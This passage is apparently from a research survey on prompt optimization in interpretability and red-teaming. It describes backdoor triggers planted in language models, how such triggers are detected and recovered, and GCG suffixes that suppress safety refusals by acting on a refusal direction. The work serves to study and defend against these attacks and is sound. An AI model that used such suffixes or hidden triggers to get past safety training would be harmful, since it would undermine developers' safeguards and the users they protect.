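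If the fluency model is the network under study, these extra words at least reflect statistics that the network has learned. But its quirks then affect what counts as fluent. For example, language models often give repeated words a high probability, so a very low cross-entropy can indicate repetition instead of good prose. A larger fluency model avoids some of these quirks but may add associations that the smaller network never learned. The gain in readability that Thompson and colleagues report is therefore not by itself a gain in accuracy.

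Replacing tokens one at a time can help separate the parts of a prompt that activate the neuron from those that only make the text fluent. For several prompts, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements at each position and recorded how far the activation fell. A neuron in layer 2 responded mainly to the last few tokens of "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", so the beginning of that prompt probably reveals little about the neuron. Neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier tokens. Another test would be to repeat the search with a different fluency model and see which tokens remain.

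A fluent prompt that strongly activates its target does not show that the target has a meaning of its own. Thompson and colleagues also optimized prompts for 50 random directions in each of seven layers, where a direction is a weighted sum of the layer's activations. Without a limit on cross-entropy, the prompts matched these directions better than anything in 100 million tokens of the Pile. When the researchers considered only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the best passages from the Pile matched slightly better. EPO therefore needed unusual text to outperform the Pile on random directions, whereas for the "example" neuron it did so at ordinary levels of fluency.

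### Different concepts in different datasets

Dataset examples do not need a fluency model, but they depend on the choice of dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activate neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In a set of Quora questions, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia sentences, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described someone pulling an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each set suggests a clear concept, but the three concepts have nothing obvious in common.

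Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Two annotators both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, but for only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Coherent top examples are weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept, since random directions have them about as often.

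Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentence furthest along a given direction is of a different kind in each dataset. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest sentences often come from one cluster and share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to that topic. Third, people see patterns that are not there, and some annotators found patterns much more often than others.

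Some neurons do, however, have a consistent relation to certain words, which the top ten sentences may not show. The researchers sorted the sentences in each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words occurred in each group. For 1.9 percent of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups in all four datasets. By chance, this would happen for 1.7 percent of pairs in one dataset and almost never in all four.

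Optimization avoids dependence on a particular dataset, but it can produce a similar illusion. Each run converges on one local maximum, and the prompts near it resemble each other because they share a starting point and a fluency model. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest prompts may not represent how a neuron typically works. Searching from several starting points can help counter this illusion, just as using several datasets can for dataset examples.

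### When a language model proposes candidates

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 715 tasks for comparing methods like EPO. In 205 tasks, the goal is to activate a chosen sparse-autoencoder feature. In 500 others, the method rewrites one sentence of a short story so that a given word becomes the likely continuation. The last ten use models with a planted trigger. Most comparisons count only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which excludes repetition and gibberish.

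Two variants of EPO use other language models, because changing one token at a time often cannot turn one fluent sentence into another. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o receives the current prompts and their activations every 50 rounds and proposes new prompts, which EPO then refines. In EPO-Inpainting, every 15 rounds, the search keeps the tokens that activate the feature most, along with some random ones, and LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text, rewrites the rest.

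On about 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than plain EPO for 60 percent, and EPO-Assist did so for 57 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for EPO-Assist runs from 47 to 66 percent, so its advantage is uncertain. All three versions produced higher activations than the strongest corpus examples for about 95 percent of features. GPT-4o alone, given those examples and a written description of the feature, did so for only 17 percent.

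A language model thus helped more when combined with the gradient search than when it guessed from examples. The candidates it proposes also impose a prior, like a fluency penalty. GPT-4o looks for a common theme in the current prompts and writes new sentences about it, which can make the theme look clearer than the feature's responses justify. EPO still checks whether the new sentences activate the feature, so it should discard a wrong theme, but it may keep irrelevant details.

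The order changed in the story tasks, where GPT-4o beat EPO in 87.5 percent of stories and EPO-Assist in 83.3 percent. GPT-4o was given the target word, while the assistant in EPO-Assist was not. EPO-Assist beat EPO in 68.8 percent of stories. As the assistant, GPT-4o-mini wrote more fluent text than GPT-4o (an average cross-entropy of 5.38 instead of 8.46) but changed the prediction less. Within the permitted fluency range, however, the GPT-4o-mini version won 60 percent of the time because more of its sentences fell within that range.

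Many of the high scores came from shortcuts. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO inserted the target word itself in 8, and EPO-Assist did so in 2. In a story about a healthcare plan, the target was "rash", in the sense of hasty. EPO's sentence mentioned shingles, fever and headache, which made the model predict the skin condition instead. A score based on activation and fluency does not measure whether a sentence fits the story.

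### Different rules, different winners

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) compared methods on 486 sparse-autoencoder features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B and scored them only on activation. Their own method, also called ADAPT, first builds prompts by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then improves the prompts using both gradient-guided token swaps and tokens drawn from the model's predictions. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that a prompt that does well early cannot displace all the others.

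ADAPT reached higher activations than GCG on 70.4 percent of features, EPO on 78.6 percent, and BEAST, which searches without gradients, on 84.0 percent. GCG beat EPO on 63.2 percent of features, although EPO had beaten GCG on 92.4 percent in *ContextBench*. Differences in the rules of the two comparisons explain much of this reversal. Graham and colleagues counted only texts in the fluency range, where GCG's prompts seldom fall. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency and gave GCG six independent searches, while EPO's search was divided among variants of one prompt at different levels of fluency. Neither result shows which method explains features better.

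The paper also contains evidence of optimizer artifacts in GCG. Final activations from runs with the same starting prompt typically differed by 20 percent of the feature's highest dataset activation. Starting from text the model had written beat starting from random tokens in 62 percent of cases.

### Tests of whether the prompt explains the feature

Cardoso and colleagues also asked whether people could recognize the feature in the prompt. Three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts that GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty of λ = 1, and ADAPT produced for 60 features. They saw a written explanation of each feature and its top dataset examples, and rated each prompt from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the examples).

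ADAPT's prompts received significantly better ratings than the others. For GCG, prompts with a higher activation relative to the dataset examples also had better ratings (a correlation of 0.645). The fluency penalty made no significant difference, and in a separate test stronger penalties lowered the activations that GCG reached. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that optimizing for activation recovers meaningful patterns. The finding also suggests that a prompt can be informative without being fluent, since a few relevant words among fragments may be enough.

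The penalty may have been too weak to matter at λ = 1, because most of the 60 features came from late layers, where activations tend to be much larger. Nobody has shown that ADAPT's better ratings come from higher activation alone, since ADAPT also imposes a prior by drawing many of its tokens from the model's own predictions.

This rating test comes closer than the activation scores to measuring how well a prompt explains a feature, but the raters had already been told what the feature detects. A magnet feature is much easier to recognize in a garbled prompt about magnetism after reading that it detects magnets. The scale also gives its top score for agreement with dataset examples. If those examples are misleading, as with neuron 221, a prompt that revealed the mistake could not get the top score.

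Graham and colleagues describe two features for which the prompts did correct an earlier explanation. EPO found that one feature responds mostly to the number "1", after its description on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, had misled GPT-4o. The other feature's top examples mentioned recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more. Anyone can check such corrections by measuring the feature's activation on new sentences, but these are individual cases, and the benchmark's score does not measure how often they occur.

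The ten models with planted triggers are a stricter test, because the right answer is known. Three of them gave wrong answers to science questions whenever the prompt contained a password. EPO recovered the password "flower" in 5.1 percent of attempts and GCG in 2.5 percent. Neither recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". A search that swaps one token at a time gets no signal from "blooming" until "flower" is also in place. EPO sometimes caused wrong answers without the password, for example by adding a second question that confused the model. Such prompts achieve the objective but are misleading about what the model learned.

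Optimizing for a better target improved the results on another of these models, which gave wrong answers when a system log contained signs that someone was auditing it. Graham and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to detect this trigger, then used EPO to maximize the classifier's output. The resulting prompts came much closer to the trigger and caused wrong answers in nearly 100 percent of cases. But the classifier was trained on examples of the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

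Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, judged prompts by their effect on behaviour. They computed the average difference between a model's activations on sycophantic examples, which agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and on other examples. They then used EPO to search for eight-token prompts that push the activations in the opposite direction. On new questions, these prompts reduced the share of sycophantic answers from Llama 3.1 8B from 72.5 to 49.9 percent. Prompts optimized for a random direction gave 74.1 percent, so the reduction depends on the chosen direction and is not a general response to strange prompts.

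This is good evidence that the prompts change behaviour, but not that their words explain the direction. Some prompts contained the letter "b", which made the model more likely to choose the answer labelled B in a test where the sycophantic answer was often A. Saini and colleagues treat 50 percent as neutral, but a model that guessed at random would also score 50 percent. Their strongest prompts were often incoherent. Starting from a natural sentence gave more readable results, partly because words from that sentence survived, as when "Let's think critically and disagree if necessary" became "think twice and ask if necessary. Yet". One prompt they found for reducing sycophancy in Llama 3.1 is readable but has no apparent connection with sycophancy: "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,".

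None of these evaluations asked people to predict a feature's activation on new text after seeing only the optimized prompts. Such a test would be the text counterpart of the image experiments, in which dataset examples usually helped people at least as much as optimized images did. A fair test would include prompts optimized for random directions and draw the new text from several datasets and the whole range of activations. For the "example" neuron, the prompts should then help people predict activations above 5 but help little with lower ones.

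## Red-teaming language models by prompt optimization

Red-teaming a language model means looking for inputs that make it behave badly, so that its developers can fix the problem before anyone exploits it. People do this by hand, but a token search such as GCG can automate it. The search works as it does for a neuron or a quotation, except that the objective is usually the probability of an output the developers do not want.

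Suppose a search finds a string of odd tokens that makes a bank's chatbot reveal another customer's balance. This proves that some input produces the behaviour, and anyone can confirm it by running the model. The string alone doesn't show whether ordinary customers will ever get such a reply, which depends on what they type. It also doesn't show why the model does it, for instance whether it has learned to obey anything that looks like a database command.

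It is hard to check whether an optimized prompt reveals why a real model fails, because there is no known answer to compare it with. Researchers therefore train a model to react to a chosen trigger string, then test whether a search finds that string or a different one that also works.

### Nearly every target, almost none of the triggers

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023. The organizers trained Pythia models to respond to 1,000 triggers with 100 target texts, ten triggers for each target. The triggers were sentences that looked harmless, such as one about investing in the company Magic Leap, and the targets were malicious texts, such as damaging computer commands. Competitors received the altered model, all the targets, and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the 800 triggers for the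 other 80.

The organizers scored two things. One was how closely the model's output matched the target when it received a submitted string. The other, called recall, was how closely the submitted strings resembled the planted triggers:

recall = average over planted triggers y of [max over submitted strings x of BLEU(x, y)],

where BLEU measures word overlap and x runs over the strings submitted for y's target. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the winning team used a version of GCG and scored 0.987 for producing the targets but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the revealed triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some words with the real ones by accident. The winners could thus produce almost any target, but their strings contained hardly any information about what the organizers had planted.

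Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attributes the gap to the enormous number of possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 3 × 10⁷⁰ strings of 15 tokens, and if only one in 10⁴⁰ forced a given target, 3 × 10³⁰ strings would still work. But a larger search would not have solved the problem, as the winning team's tests show. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, started GCG at the planted triggers. It stayed at only about 33 percent of them and moved from the others to strings that made the target even more probable. Since GCG usually left the planted triggers even when it started there, it would seldom stop at them when it started elsewhere.

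The team, which also developed EPO, tried several changes to the objective to favour the planted triggers, but none succeeded. This may be partly because the organizers had trained the models to resist standard searches. In the models from an earlier phase of the competition, only 5.5 percent of the planted triggers were local optima.

When Straznickas and colleagues searched for a string that produces one target, the search went much faster if it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes needing only one to three steps. The triggers may therefore share a mechanism inside the model, perhaps as a result of how they were planted. The team did not identify it, and neither of the competition's scores would have rewarded them for doing so.

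### Recognizing a planted trigger in images

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could use optimized images to recognize what triggers an image classifier's mistakes. They trained a ResNet50 to make 12 specific mistakes, each with its own trigger. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face, and four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of jellybeans. The other four were objects that occur naturally in photographs. For example, the network tended to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas.

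Nine methods then synthesized images for each mistake, and a separate group of 100 participants for each method tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be correct 12.5 percent of the time, and no single method raised average accuracy above 50 percent. None reliably helped participants identify the style triggers.

Two of the methods maximized the same f, the output unit of the class that the network wrongly chose. One searched in Fourier coordinates, as Olah and colleagues had done, and showed no convincing evidence of success. The other used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position in the image, and it was among the best methods. The difference in results came from how each search built its images, so someone who had tried only the Fourier version might have concluded that the tested network had no hidden flaw.

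Participants scored best when they saw the images from all nine methods, though not by a significant margin. Casper and colleagues recommend combining methods because each imposes a different prior. They also note that planted associations are unusually strong, so ordinary flaws may be much harder to find. Naming a trigger without a list of options would also be harder.

### Traces that planting leaves in a model

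In a 2024 competition, one participant recovered a planted trigger exactly. The organizers safety-trained five Llama 2 models but taught each to drop its safety behaviour whenever a request ended in a secret string, the trigger (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). Teams looked for a string for each model, and a separate model scored how harmful the answers were.

Krystof Mitka found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" in one model and all but the final exclamation mark of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" in another. He compared the models' token embeddings instead of searching for inputs that produced the worst answers. All five models came from the same base, and a trigger's tokens occur unusually often in the altered training data, so their embeddings should differ from those in the other four models. In the latter model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly, and he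 guessed that "Global" and "ing" completed the phrase. The organizers had also told participants that some triggers were readable English. The winning team made a similar comparison, which cut 32,000 candidate tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models.

The same team also used a gradient-guided search. On the apple-juice model, it found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger and produced more harmful answers than the trigger did. Comparing embeddings had recovered the trigger itself on that model, but Rando and colleagues note that an auditor will rarely have several models that share a base and have different planted triggers.

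Methods from 2026 look for traces of a backdoor in a single model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, which often include the examples used to plant the trigger. The scanner then ranks recurring strings by their effect on the model, such as making its output almost deterministic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models with fixed outputs and none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a false-alarm rate of up to about 20 percent remains plausible. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

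*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for triggers in a model's weights without running the model. In two small models, its method's top candidate was a token of the trigger for all 14 ordinary planted triggers. When an attacker changed the training to hide the trace that a trigger leaves in the weights, the method succeeded in none of 16 cases. In the eight models where the attacker had only covered the trace with noise, the trigger still worked every time. A carefully planted trigger may therefore lack the traces that careless planting leaves.

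Trigger search has also improved. *CSO-LLM* (2026) introduced a method for recovering triggers from language models trained as classifiers. Older methods found a one-token trigger in some tests but did much worse with the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applied the CSO-LLM method to models trained to write needlessly long answers.

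| Planted trigger | Newer method, percent recovered | Baseline, percent recovered |
|---|---|---|
| "seriously" | 100 | 100 |
| "Tell me seriously" | 80 to 100 | 23 to 63 |
| "Briefly" | 70 to 95 | 0 |

(The ranges cover four models and, for the first two triggers, two datasets.) These triggers are far shorter than the sentences in the 2023 challenge, so the results do not show that the earlier problem is solved.

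A method can also give a clue to the trigger without finding a string that works. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama 2 model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Its method ranked phrases about deployment first, including "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour, so an auditor who counted only successful prompts would have missed the clue. The winners in 2023, by contrast, had working strings that revealed almost nothing about the triggers.

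### Whether a different string uses the planted mechanism

A string that differs from the planted trigger can still be informative about the mechanism. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted triggers often work, and in some models a single token of the trigger is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise used words other than the planted ones to get harmful responses from altered language models. Training taught these models a looser rule than intended, which other inputs satisfy as well as the planted string. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) therefore treats finding any working trigger and finding the planted one as separate problems.

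To test whether different inputs use the same mechanism, one has to look inside the model. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, did so for image classifiers. They computed the average activations of a layer on ordinary images, μ_clean, and on the same images with the trigger added, μ_trig, and took the direction from one to the other:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖.

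They then searched for small changes to an image that produce the planted output and also move the activations along the direction d. These changes looked nothing like the trigger, but they still worked more than 90 percent of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance.

Their search rewards movement along d, so the results move that way, as expected. It is more informative that an ordinary adversarial search, which rewards only the output, could end in the same region of activation space. However, d counts largely as evidence for the target class in the final layer, so any image that the network assigns to that class may move along d to some extent, with or without a planted trigger. Measuring how far ordinary photographs of the target class lie along d would show how much of the alignment is specific to the trigger.

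Even the exact trigger can be a poor guide to how a model normally produces the same output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Linear classifiers that detect the language from the model's activations still classified it as English through the middle and later layers. The model carried the signal to switch in directions that its usual representation of language does not use.

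*LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models with similar language-switching triggers. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features from the residual stream, which carries activations from layer to layer, suppressed the switch.

### Strings that stop a model from refusing

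Safety-trained models learn to refuse harmful requests, and nobody has planted a trigger that overrides this training. Researchers have used GCG to find suffixes, short strings at the end of a request, that make the models comply. In the work that introduced GCG, some suffixes also worked on models that were not used in the search. If that were true in general, the suffixes would have to exploit something that many models share.

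Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer between 13 open models and found it inconsistent. Suffixes found on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not reliably work on the other. Transfer was especially poor to models whose safety training had used preferences between answers rather than only examples of good answers. A suffix that works on one model is therefore weak evidence about another. The experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, and suffixes may transfer better or worse between newer models.

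Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied what distinguishes suffixes that also work on requests other than the one they were made for. For each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, they used 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each of these 10,000 suffixes on the other 99 requests.

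Their main measure builds on work from 2024, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues had identified a refusal direction v. It is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes refusals of harmful ones less common. If a is the activation on a request and a′ the activation once the suffix is there, then

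push = a·v − a′·v

measures how far the suffix moves the model away from refusal. With v = (1, 0), for example, a suffix that changes the activation from (3, 1) to (1, 2) has a push of 2. It also moves the activation by 1 at right angles to v, which Ball and colleagues measured separately.

Suffixes with a larger push succeeded more often on all four models. In an analysis that included all the activation measures, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by 3 to 37, depending on the model. Sideways movement had a smaller effect, raising the odds in two models and lowering them in the other two. Similarity between the original request and the new one explained at most 5 percent of the variation in success. A suffix therefore seems to act mainly on the model's tendency to refuse, largely regardless of the subject of the request.

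There is good evidence that unreadable strings act on a real mechanism. The refusal direction is derived from readable requests, not optimized strings, and changing it changes whether the model refuses. The least successful suffixes hardly moved the activations along this direction, so the movement is not just a general response to odd text.

But the measurement is taken at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. A suffix that makes the model comply must have lowered its tendency to refuse by then, whatever happened in the earlier layers. In GoogLeNet, optimized images and photographs also became more alike only in the last third of the network, close to the output they shared. The refusal direction may similarly be a late step that many different causes share. The correlation does not show which tokens of the suffix matter or what the earlier layers do with them.

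A direct test would keep the suffix and reset only the activation along v to its value without the suffix. If the model refused again, the suffix would work largely through this direction. If it still complied, the change along v would be a side effect or only one of several causes.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, studied how suffixes affect many concepts at once. For each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, they had language models write 1,000 stories about each side and took the difference between the average activations. Adding the suffixes shifted activations towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets before the model began its answer.

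These labels may be misleading because the researchers chose the 1,036 pairs for their relevance to AI safety and alignment, and show only the four largest shifts in each model. A suffix that mainly affected how the model handles computer code, for example, might still be described in terms of safety, so the list acts like an imposed prior on the explanation. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large value can come from a neighbouring or correlated direction and that such readings do not identify specific mechanisms.

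They also pushed a model's activations away from the dangerous concepts while it answered requests that had suffixes appended, and scored how harmful the answers were. For comparison, they did the same with random directions.

| Model | No intervention | Random directions | Away from the dangerous concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

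In Qwen3-8B, random directions achieved a third of the reduction, so part of the effect came simply from disturbing the model, and the rest depended on the concepts. The concept directions therefore influence harmful answers and may be useful for a defence, and refusals of harmless requests did not increase. The result is weaker evidence about the suffixes, because pushing a model away from harmful content should reduce that content whatever caused it.

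### What a failed search is worth

A failed search for a bad input does not prove that a model is safe, because a better search might find one. In the 2023 challenge, the publicly released version of GCG scored 0.068 for producing the targets, while the winning team's version scored 0.987 on the same altered model and targets, using the same type of gradient search. Someone who had run only the released version would have wrongly concluded that most of the targets could not be produced.

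Bayes' rule gives the weight of a failure. Suppose a developer thinks that a model is as likely as not to have a certain flaw, and the search would find the flaw 7 percent of the time if it existed. After a failed search, the probability of the flaw is

0.5 × 0.93 / (0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5) = 0.48,

hardly lower than before. With a search that finds such flaws 99 percent of the time, the probability would fall to 1 percent. The same empty result means very different things in the two cases, and a report that mentions only the failure leaves out the number that matters.

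Whether a search succeeds also depends partly on chance. Meade and colleagues found that two of three suffixes optimized on a pair of Llama 2 models drew no harmful response from either model. If each independent run has a one in three chance of success, three runs will all fail about 30 percent of the time. The researchers claim only that the search does not reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist for the models on which theirs failed. They ask future researchers to report how many runs they made.

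A developer can estimate how often a search would succeed by planting known triggers in copies of a model, running the search on the copies and counting the successes. The estimate applies only to flaws that resemble the planted ones. In the tests by Graham and colleagues, EPO sometimes recovered a one-word password but never a two-word one, so a success rate measured on one-word passwords would have been too high for two-word passwords. A strongly planted association may also be easier to find than a flaw that arose by accident.

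Maloyan concludes from the 2023 results that developers should prioritise controlling the training data over auditing a finished model. This makes sense for planted triggers, which somebody has to put into the data. Controlling the data helps less with behaviour that emerges from ordinary data, where there may be no suspicious example to remove.

### From one prompt to a probability

An optimized string says almost nothing about how often ordinary use will produce a behaviour. If a string consists of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the chance of typing exactly that string at random is about one in 10⁹⁰. This matters little when the worry is deliberate misuse, because an attacker can copy the string. For accidental failures, though, the relevant quantity is

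p = Σ P(x) b(x), summed over all prompts x,

where P(x) is the probability of prompt x in use and b(x) is 1 if the prompt produces the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The simplest estimate comes from running the model on prompts drawn from P. If p is one in 100 million, even a million prompts will probably show nothing.

Search can help through importance sampling. Instead of drawing prompts from P, one draws them from another distribution q that favours the behaviour, and corrects for the difference:

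p ≈ (1/n) Σ b(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the n prompts drawn.

Suppose prompts consist of two tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, and only "amber seven" produces the behaviour. The probability of drawing that prompt is 1/10,000², or 10⁻⁸. After a search finds that both words matter, we can sample from a distribution q that picks each word half the time in its position. About a quarter of the draws then produce the behaviour, and each of these is given a weight of 10⁻⁸/0.25 = 4 × 10⁻⁸. Averaging over all draws, with the others counted as zero, gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁸, and a few hundred draws are enough to get close to the true probability.

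The estimate can be too low if the search misses inputs that produce the behaviour. If "violet nine" also produces it but the search missed it, q gives that input a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, so a thousand draws will almost certainly not include it. The estimate then stays near 10⁻⁸ although the true value is 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the sample contains no sign of the error. Searches on language models may miss many such inputs, since the winners of the 2023 challenge found working strings far from the planted ones.

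*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods of this kind on transformers with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated how often a given token would be the model's most probable next token when prompts were drawn from a precisely defined distribution. The models were small enough to run billions of times, so the true frequencies were known. Importance sampling guided by gradients did better than fitting a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolating into its tail, and both did better than plain sampling. However, producing a single token is a far simpler behaviour than revealing a customer's balance, and nobody can write down P exactly for a deployed model.

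Erik Jones and colleagues took a different approach in 2025, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers vary, so each query has some probability p of producing the behaviour, which is usually tiny. They estimate p for a limited set of test queries and forecast the largest p among the much larger number of queries that users will send. To do so they convert p into a score,

s = −log(−log p),

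and use the fact that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line.

If the slope of that line is −a, then sending k times as many queries raises the highest expected score by log(k)/a. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has p = 10⁻⁶, which is a score of −2.63, and a is 3. Among a million queries, the highest score should rise by log(1,000)/3 = 2.30 to about −0.32, which corresponds to a probability of 0.25. So even if no query in the test seemed dangerous, one query in a million could produce the behaviour a quarter of the time.

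Jones and colleagues made useful forecasts of behaviours such as assistance with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Their method needs no optimized string, but the test queries must resemble those that users will send. If the users change, or someone deliberately searches for bad inputs, the straight line fitted to the old queries no longer applies.

### Investigator models and their own habits

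To learn what a user might plausibly type, a red team needs prompts that people could have written. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, which Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues published in 2025, trains a second language model to write them. This investigator receives a description or an example of a behaviour y and proposes a prompt x that should produce it. Ideally it would draw its prompts from

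P(x | y) ∝ P(y | x) P(x),

where P(y | x) is the probability that the model under test responds with y and P(x) is high for natural prompts. This is the general objective with λ = 1 again, except that the investigator learns to propose prompts for any behaviour and does not need a new search each time.

The investigator first learns to predict prompts from responses, using ordinary prompt-response pairs. It then writes prompts to elicit chosen behaviours, and training favours those that work better on the target model. This stage alone tends to produce prompts that use the same few strategies, so further rounds penalize prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written. In one test, the resulting prompts made the target model state a chosen falsehood 85 percent of the time.

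Readable prompts make it easier to guess why a model fails, and a researcher can test the guess by varying the prompt. If a model repeats a falsehood when the prompt presents it as part of a history lesson, the researcher can keep the lesson and change the falsehood, or keep the falsehood and change the lesson. It is difficult to think of a variation worth testing when the prompt contains an unreadable suffix.

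But the investigator's prior, which comes from its training, affects what it finds. Suppose two prompts can produce the same behaviour. One has a prior probability of 10⁻³ and works 1 percent of the time, and the other has a prior probability of 10⁻⁹ and always works. The products are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, so an ideal investigator would propose the unreliable prompt 10,000 times as often. This preference is correct if the prior matches what users type. But if the second prompt is a planted trigger, or a format that only another program would send, the investigator will probably never find it.

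The investigator's success rate also does not measure how frequent a behaviour is. An 85 percent success rate applies to prompts written to cause the behaviour, and the penalty on repeated strategies deliberately makes unusual prompts more common. The prompts could still help to estimate the frequency, because the investigator is a language model and assigns a probability to each prompt it writes. It could therefore serve as the distribution q in importance sampling, if someone has a realistic model of P. The investigator's prior would then no longer bias the estimate, but the sample would still lack prompts that the investigator almost never writes.

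An investigator that learned to write from conversations probably wouldn't produce a system log like the one that triggered a model in Graham and colleagues' tests, however long it trained. Investigators with different training data would miss different inputs, and GCG, whose objective doesn't reward natural text, could search for inputs that none of them would write. A developer could measure what each method adds by planting some triggers written as conversation and others written as logs or code, then recording which ones each method finds.
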